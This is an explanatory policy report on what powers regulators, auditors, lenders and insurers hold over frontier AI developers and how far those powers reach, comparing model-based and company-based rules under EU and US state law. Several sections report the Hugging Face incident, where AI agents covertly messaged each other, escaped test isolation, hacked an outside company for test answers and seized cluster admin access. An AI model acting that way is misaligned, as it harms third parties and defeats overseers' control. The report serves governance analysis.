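# What powers should outside parties hold over frontier AI developers, and how far should they reach?

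## What is an oversight right, and what can it apply to?

An oversight right is an outside party's legal or contractual power to obtain information from an AI developer, or to examine the developer, object to its decisions, stop it or manage it. Regulators hold such rights under statute. Auditors, lenders and insurers mostly get theirs by contract. This report covers frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was Elon Musk's xAI until it merged into SpaceX.

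### What a developer owns and does

A developer's central asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can copy them and run the model elsewhere. The developer also has the code that trains and runs its models, staff who understand that code, and access to a very large number of chips. It uses the chips to train new models on data, run research experiments, and run finished models for customers. It also uses its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the version that staff use often has weaker safeguards than the product, and it may have permission to read the company's code, change some of it, and launch training runs.

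AI developers often use chips that belong to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI, and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a share sale names at least eight suppliers. Anthropic runs the capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving customers, and most of the rest paid for training, research and internal use.

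OpenAI and Anthropic are stand-alone companies, while the other three developers are units of large groups. Google's chips serve Google DeepMind, other Google businesses and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Fortune (2026) describes SpaceX as a combination of rockets, satellite internet, an AI training cluster and a social media platform. Its AI unit, which includes the social network X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The whole company brought in $18.67 billion in 2025.

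### How strong a right is

The mildest power is a right to receive information. California has such a right under SB 53, its frontier AI law, which requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. As Kwon and Casper point out, developers do not have to send the underlying test data. Because the recipient relies on what the developer writes, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such reports cover what a model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards apply and who is in charge.

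A right to examine lets the outside party inspect a developer's materials directly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let federal officials request code, data and model weights.

A right to object lets the outside party contest a decision and requires the developer to respond, but the developer still makes the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for the challenge to be recorded before the developer acts, along with whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored it. If the developer logs the objection after acting, the record proves only that somebody disagreed.

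A right to stop lets an outside party issue a stop order, a binding instruction to halt, restrict or withdraw a model, a training run or an internal use. The developer can still choose what to do instead. A right to manage removes that choice too, because the outside party makes the company's decisions, as an administrator does when running an insolvent firm for its creditors.

Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that at most laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. That is a fair description of evaluators and auditors, but it fits governments less well. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

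A party may hold only some of these powers, and it may hold a severe one without the milder ones. Bank supervisors have the full range, from asking questions to issuing warnings to giving orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the mild steps work because the severe ones are available. A bank has little reason to heed a warning if it knows that no order can follow. A lender, by contrast, may be able to halt a project by demanding its money back after one missed payment, even if it has never seen a safety test.

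### What a right covers

A right's coverage is separate from its strength. An asset-specific right covers only named things, such as one model, one data centre or one set of chips. A right over an activity covers a kind of conduct, such as training with more than a stated amount of computing power, whichever model is involved. A firm-wide right covers the whole company. A right over the corporate group also covers the parent company and the parent's other businesses.

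Financial regulators have argued over a similar choice for years. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Bank for International Settlements, 2022) defines activity-based rules as those that directly constrain an activity on its own, and entity-based rules as those that constrain a combination of activities at the level of the firm.

"Broad" is a poor description of an oversight right because strength and coverage vary independently. A duty to send a regulator one annual letter about all of a company's models is mild despite its wide coverage, while a power to decide who may use a model is severe even if it covers only one.

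### Purpose, trigger and time

Three further limits can narrow a right without changing its strength or coverage. One is a purpose limit, which confines the right's use to a stated end, such as preventing catastrophic harm. An inspector who visits a developer to check how it protects its model weights could not use the visit to investigate its taxes. The stated purpose can extend well beyond catastrophic harm. Brundage and colleagues, for example, would have auditors examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

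A trigger is an event that must happen before anyone can use the right. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall to a preset level. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar published list of triggers for AI, which could include starting a training run above a stated size or letting AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) operate outside a sealed test environment. They concede that a trigger leaves room for judgment. Somebody still has to define the event, measure it and confirm that it has occurred, and a developer that helps write the list can set the thresholds so high that nothing crosses them.

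A time limit can apply to an oversight right itself or to a particular use of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want emergency stops to be short unless an independent body extends them. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, audit findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A finding can go out of date within days if the developer changes the software around the model.

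Proposals for AI governance tend to neglect timing. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyzes five American proposals in terms of why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. These questions correspond roughly to a right's purpose, coverage, holder and strength. The paper leaves out the question of when, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which measures should come.

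### Who the outside parties are

Regulators act for the public and want to prevent harm to it, including to people who have no dealings with the developer. A legislature can give them strong powers, but they start with little information. They can learn about a released model from user complaints, press coverage and outside research. These sources don't cover a model that only staff use, so a regulator may not know it exists.

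Auditors and verifiers want to produce findings that others will rely on. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that operates it. Their term "audit" covers both. For this work, auditors and verifiers need access more than any power to stop a developer. Some evaluators do embedded assessments, in which they get an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. Independent verification organizations would be government-licensed private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Findings may be less reliable when a developer pays its auditor, because the developer can look for a more lenient one the next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

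Lenders want to be repaid, so they protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in a loan contract that give the lender further rights if the borrower breaks them. Sometimes they also take a security interest, a claim on particular property that the lender can enforce if the borrower defaults. The sums are large. SpaceX disclosed debt of $29.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. A lender has reason to care about a dangerous model if the danger threatens the borrower's income or the property securing the loan. Harm to strangers does not affect repayment unless it leads to a lawsuit or fine against the borrower.

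Some loans also give the lender a stake in fast growth. Anthropic has issued convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that a change in the value of those notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the company's loss in the first half of 2026. The charge arose mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable, which was a gain for the holders. Such investors may not press a developer to slow down. According to the same filing, Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A right to examine Anthropic would therefore be useful to either company for reasons unrelated to safety.

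Insurers want fewer and smaller claims, so they want safeguards they can check. In other industries they have obtained these by attaching conditions to cover, and the insurer Beazley now asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Insurers have little influence over frontier developers, because a developer that already bears most of its own losses gives up little by refusing to answer an insurer's questions. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

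### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Alder sells Model A and Model B and has a more capable, unreleased Model C. Alder's engineers use Model C to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. All three models run on chips that Alder rents from a cloud company. The table compares a regulator's rights over Model A with the same rights over the whole of Alder.

| Strength | Over Model A only | Over the whole company |
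|---|---|---|
| To be told | Test results and incidents for Model A | The same for every model, plus planned training runs and the uses of Model C |
| To examine | Testing Model A and inspecting its weights | Access to any team's systems and files |
| To object | A challenge to a new version of Model A | A challenge to any decision, from a training run to a merger |
| To stop | Taking Model A off the market | Halting any model, training run or internal use |
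| To manage | Deciding who may use Model A and with what safeguards | Running Alder, including its hiring and spending |

A right over Model A does not cover Model C, the only system in the company that can alter Alder's code. It also does not cover Model B, even if both products share a flaw from the same training data. A badly drafted right that identifies the model only by name may lapse if Alder retrains Model A slightly and sells it as Model A2. Kwon and Casper find a related gap in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which specifies which changes to a system require a new disclosure between regular reports.

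A stop order against Model A, though meant to restrain Alder, might also speed up the work that the regulator cannot see. The order would idle the chips that served Model A's customers, and if Alder pools its computing capacity as Anthropic does, it could use them for Model C or the next training run. Any speedup might last only until the lost revenue began to hurt Alder.

Something close to Model C has already caused harm. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two models took part, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and the internal one was the main driver, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) described it as a research prototype that it never intended to release. An oversight right limited to released models would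 have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the same gap in European law, where the relevant duties begin once a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper read the European rules as covering at least some internal use, so the gap may be narrower.

The regulator could apply the right to the chips instead of the model, but the cloud company owns them and may let other customers use the same buildings, and Alder can copy Model C's weights to another supplier's machines. A right over an activity would work better here. If it covered any model with permission to launch training runs, it would apply to Model C and its successor without naming either. The regulator would still have to find out that the activity was happening, and might have to rely on what Alder tells it.

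A firm-wide right closes these gaps, but it has drawbacks. It covers Model C and any later models, along with customers' conversations with Models A and B, staff pay, legal advice and Alder's negotiations with its cloud company. If the right includes a power to stop, a hospital that relies on Model B could lose access to it because of a fault in Model C. Brundage and colleagues favour examining the whole organisation because risk arises from software, hardware and management together. Their argument is about what an auditor should examine, and it does not by itself justify a power to halt everything the auditor can see.

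If a satellite operator then bought Alder, a right over the group would extend to the satellites. At SpaceX, such a right would cover an internet service that had 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026, according to Fortune. A power to examine everything in SpaceX's data centres might also expose the work of a competitor, Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from SpaceX.

The other limits can narrow a firm-wide right over Alder while still covering Model C. For example, the regulator might be able to examine any model, solely to prevent catastrophic harm, for 90 days after a model escapes its test environment. The usefulness of that right would depend heavily on its trigger. In late May, OpenAI staff saw models reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A right that began with the first escape would have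 given an outsider weeks to act before the July breach. If the right had required proven damage to a third party, it would have begun only after the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

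## Should oversight attach to the model or to the company?

Lawmakers regulating frontier AI have to decide which developers to cover and what to require of them. Both decisions can depend on the model or on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main case for the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published that July by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Dean Ball has since worked in the White House science office and is now at OpenAI, which any such law would cover. California is still working out its own approach, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report on implementing the state's SB 53, counts the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape that approach for years.

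### How each kind of rule works

A model-based rule applies to a model because of one of its properties, usually its training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A later amendment added that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. Developers of models above the threshold would have had to submit plans to test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Under a purely model-based rule, the developer repeats the calculation for each new model and has no duties for models below the threshold.

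An entity-based rule applies to a company because of a property of the company itself, such as its revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The duties apply to the company's conduct. It might have to report regularly on any dangerous new ability it has found in any model it is training, storing or running, and to disclose between reports any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. Under such a rule Alder, the invented developer, would gain nothing by retraining Model A and selling it as Model A2, because no duty depends on whether A2 counts as a new model.

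*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommends choosing a threshold that fits the aim of the law. For example, lawmakers can use staff numbers or revenue to spare start-ups, or test models for a dangerous ability if they want to prevent its misuse.

| Threshold | When the figure becomes available | Can an outsider check it? | Main weakness |
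|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Perhaps, through whoever runs the data centre | A poor guide to risk |
| Performance on tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Yes, by repeating the tests | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | With difficulty, if anyone can download the model | Misses unreleased models |
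| Company spending or revenue | From budgets and annual accounts | Yes, through the accounts | Misses small developers and may draw in unrelated business |

Checking developers' training compute figures matters because a developer may otherwise exempt itself from oversight. Regulators now largely rely on developers to report those figures accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

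### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Compute became the usual threshold for good reasons. For years, models improved predictably as developers used more computing power in initial training. Caputo (2025) explains that a regulator could therefore roughly estimate a new model's capabilities from the compute used to train it. The burden on industry also looked light. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

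Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Their main evidence is o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more computing power to think with. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the size of the effect. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers.

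Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to restart. They also describe a harder case, in which a covered model helps discover a more efficient design that the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. State legislatures could answer these questions differently, so one state might cover a model that another exempts.

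A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, enough to go from the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations to SB 1047's 10²⁶. A threshold that covers only frontier models today will soon cover many ordinary models too, and regulators will have to divide their limited attention among them.

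LawAI, a legal research institute, defends compute thresholds by arguing that governments in every field have to draw a line somewhere on a continuous scale, and that officials can update the numbers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that changing the number cannot fix a measure that no longer tracks what models can do. Their reply is persuasive against using compute alone, but less so against using it as an easy first filter, which is the role that both Ansari and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* give it.

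Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on a model's dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about how to measure the most worrying ones, such as deceiving the developer. They add that a developer would have a reason not to look for an ability if finding it brought the company under regulation. That incentive is much weaker if the law already covers the company and requires it to look.

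### Risks outside any one model

The rest of their case is about what the duties should be. A developer might guard a powerful training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages the systems that keep its models safe. Testing the developer's models would not reveal either problem.

Other risks come from combining models. A capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that contains dangerous biological data may each be fairly safe alone, but a company that runs both could connect them. Many small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them crosses a compute threshold.

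Internal use adds further risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer using its own model to make money on financial markets. The danger there depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software involved. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how a model that writes research code could quietly bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and so affect later models.

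Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks and contrast them with drug makers. A failure in a bank's processes may turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because the manufacturer changes its procedures. A model that runs on its developer's servers is more like the bank's product, since the developer keeps changing the software and safeguards around it. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, because once anyone can download the weights, the developer's later conduct makes little difference to the copies.

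A law could identify companies by the models they have trained, instead of by a spending threshold, and then impose duties on security, staff vetting and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law could be a sensible intermediate step.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the problems began in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started training several research models in May and June, including the one that later drove the attack. Many of the training environments gave the models no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. From 12 May agents found ways to leave each other messages anyway, and on 26 May one reached the internet. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that the agents had been misusing and resumed its cybersecurity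 tests. By 8 July the agents could again message each other and reach the internet.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, looking for answers to the test they were taking. Over the following week they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement two days later.

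The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, along with credentials for its messaging platform. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

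A rule about released models would not have covered the internal model, and it might also have failed to catch the danger from GPT-5.6 Sol, because the version in the tests ran with fewer safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside the ordinary ChatGPT software with its standard instructions, so a regulator who tested only the product would have learned little about the risk inside the company. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but it supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's claim that safety often depends on the systems around a model.

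Several of the failures were organisational. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of warning signs that another team had seen in late May. OpenAI already automatically monitored the written reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents, but it did not do so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) traces the incident to the company's choices about test conditions, objectives and safeguards. Anthropic had a similar problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

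The incident is therefore strong evidence for duties on a company's conduct, but weaker evidence for a company-based threshold. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold that applied from the start of training could have covered both. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes his model-based bill would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required annual outside audits of developers' safety practices, although nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the gap in monitoring.

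SB 53, by contrast, takes a company's revenue into account. It covered the right company, but a state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says reportable incidents are those involving death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk.

### Google, Meta and unrelated business

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against general company-level thresholds, partly because they may not distinguish a company's AI work from the rest of its business. A threshold based on total revenue could cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this problem by counting only spending on AI development.

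Their threshold does not solve the problem for Google or Meta, which spend heavily on AI and also run very large businesses in search, advertising and social media. Duties that address a developer's activities "considered as a whole" could extend to all of those businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less unrelated business, so the same law would intrude less on them. The sample text also does not specify which company it covers. If it covers only Google DeepMind, it may miss spending and equipment elsewhere in the group, and if it covers the parent company, it includes everything the group owns.

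Rules could use AI spending to decide which companies are covered, then limit those companies' duties to AI development. The Hugging Face incident shows why that boundary is hard to draw. The agents escaped through a general-purpose software service that OpenAI ran for its research. In a conglomerate, AI researchers may share such services, as well as login systems and data centres, with the rest of the business, so an inspector limited to the AI division might miss the weak point.

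A better rule would extend oversight only to the models and what they could reach. An inspector could examine a shared login system because a model might break into it, but would have no reason to examine advertising prices or employees' pay. The inspector would still have access to some systems that serve unrelated customers, so a conglomerate would face more intrusion than a stand-alone laboratory. The conglomerate could reduce that intrusion by separating its AI research from its other systems, which would also make a model's escape less harmful.

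### Dangerous models from small developers

A spending threshold misses developers that build dangerous models cheaply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with great influence. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this point and add that dangerous abilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. They write that they have no very good answer to that problem, but they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They maintain that the most advanced developers would still need their own rules.

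This concession has since become more important. OpenAI said in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those its agents had used. A $1 billion threshold would not cover a small company that built or adapted such a model.

A compute threshold might not cover it either. Ansari describes ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under such a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of other models. The objection therefore counts against both kinds of threshold and favours regulating models by what they can do. European law partly does this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the EU sets its compute threshold lower than American bills do and lets regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

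### Evasion, discretion and cost

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Brookings reports that critics of SB 53 worry developers will train models just under the compute threshold, or arrange their operations to avoid the revenue threshold. A company facing a spending threshold could divide its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

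The reply works well for the leading developers, which are few and closely watched. Evasion is a more serious problem among companies near the threshold, which attract less attention and could escape the law through a modest change in their accounts.

Discretion is a harder problem, because a duty to report decisions that carry a "substantial" risk requires judgment in a way that a numerical compute threshold does not. Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't specify how demanding the duties should be. Their framework could support anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A legislature could start with disclosure and later allow permanent supervision without changing which companies the law covers.

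Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to a later post by Ball, argues against treating AI as a single object of governance, because any risk can then justify sweeping oversight. A law could reduce this danger by stating which activity each duty covers. Model-based rules also give officials discretion, because they have to decide what counts as training and may start auditing training practices to catch developers who keep their models just below the threshold.

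Cost is a particular worry for new competitors. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter article from AI Central, argues that audits and legal duties require compliance staff whom large laboratories can afford more easily than open-weight developers can. It adds that the proposals made after the Hugging Face incident suit the companies behind them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 that August. A company's self-interest is a reason to look closely at who would bear the cost of its proposal, though the proposal may still be right.

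A high spending threshold deals with this objection because it exempts start-ups altogether, whereas a fixed compute line would gradually bring them in as computing became cheaper. But a threshold high enough to spare start-ups will also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to develop.

### Mixed designs

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's intermediate design, any developer that had trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations would take on duties covering its wider conduct, including internal use of its models and staff vetting. The design would still depend on counting compute, which is difficult.

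The reverse design fits the Hugging Face evidence better. A company's spending would determine whether the law covered it, and its duties would depend on its particular models and activities. A model on sale might need a public description of how it should behave, while an unreleased model might need monitoring from the start of training. Oversight of internal use could begin with the proposal in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) that outside evaluators examine how developers monitor their AI agents, what those agents can access, and whether the models behave as intended.

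OpenAI's new internal policy has a similar structure. It requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy applies across the company's research, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A law could impose the same duty on every company above a spending threshold, although it would need a measure of capability that did not refer to one company's product.

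Within Google or Meta, such a duty would apply only in the parts of the business where AI agents worked. As the company used agents in more places, less of its unrelated business would be protected. But the duty would still concern only the agents, and would not give a regulator a reason to review those departments' other work.

Small developers need a separate rule. One option is to let a regulator designate an individual model for oversight after tests show a dangerous ability, whatever the developer spends. Somebody would have to find and test such models, and a small developer that kept its model private might escape notice. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the tests, but by then nobody can recall the copies.

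## What can regulators demand under the laws now in force?

The EU's AI Act is the only European or American law on frontier AI that lets a regulator examine a model without the developer's consent and order it off the market. The American state laws mainly require developers to publish documents and report risks, and the federal government's pre-release review is voluntary. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's enforcement powers followed in August. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law will not require audits until 2028.

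### Which developers the laws cover

The state laws resemble the mixed design that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as an intermediate step. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define both terms in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the same two thresholds for California.

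Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to large developers. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory inside Google or Meta is large regardless of its own revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could stay below the revenue threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would include it.

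The New York and Illinois definitions count the compute used for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model, which settles one dispute about how to calculate the total. They leave open how to treat synthetic training data and failed runs. The duties don't apply to models below the threshold. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving these models, so if a small reasoning model like o1-mini caused a serious accident, its developer would have no duty under the act to report it.

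The AI Act has no revenue threshold. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for models that pose a systemic risk. Because the EU's compute threshold is lower than the American one, these stricter duties apply to more models.

### Documents and evaluations in Europe

The European Commission enforces these rules, mostly through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the act, it can ask a provider for the documentation that the act requires, and for anything else it needs in order to assess compliance. The wording in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) also allows a panel of independent scientists to ask the Commission to send such a request. A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can face a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI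 Office Actually Have?*

An Article 91 request can cover a company's procedures as well as a model's technical file, because both may be relevant to compliance. It cannot cover matters unrelated to the act, such as the company's merger plans.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 92* shows no changes from the Digital Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the AI Act. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines.

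The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies what access can include. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it, and it can demand every level of access the provider's employees have. It can set minimum connection speeds so that delays do not spoil the tests. It can also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the testers did.

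The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners or staff with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one within a period covering at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A ban might have excluded many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since developers are their usual clients. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

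The right to evaluate applies to a specific model, but it can extend far into a company. If the Commission evaluated Alder's Model A, its inspectors might need to see servers and internal tools that Model A shares with the unreleased Model C. They could not use the same request to test Model C, because access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Whether the Commission could open a separate evaluation of Model C is less clear, because the extent to which the act covers internal use is unsettled.

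### European orders and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. If the provider offers its own commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, and it can reopen the case if the provider breaks them.

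In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens a case. The regulation allows it to keep a model off the market on an initial finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. Because this stop order requires evidence of an infringement as well as danger, the Commission might not be able to use it against a dangerous model built by a compliant developer.

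A market ban would also leave the developer's staff free to use the model. The regulation gives such a ban only as an example of an interim measure, so the Commission might try to restrict internal use too. It would then have to show that the internal use probably broke the act, which again depends on whether the act covers Model C.

Article 101 of the act, as adopted in 2024, caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission counted the whole of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $560 million, even for an offence that concerns one model.

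Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file. They may use it only in that case or related ones, and may share it only with people who have signed the disclosure terms. These limits matter to developers because the file in one developer's case may contain a competitor's secrets.

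The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation, such as a request for access to a model, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

### What the states make developers publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for the framework to cover, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's controls. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that California and New York require identical frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety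 Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits the purposes these duties can serve. A risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Social harms such as addiction to AI fall outside the definition.

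Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow it. This gives the developer's promises legal force, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. If Alder promises to monitor every agent that can launch a training run, one unmonitored agent is a violation, but if it promises only "appropriate" monitoring, a state would struggle to prove a violation. The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement may be true.

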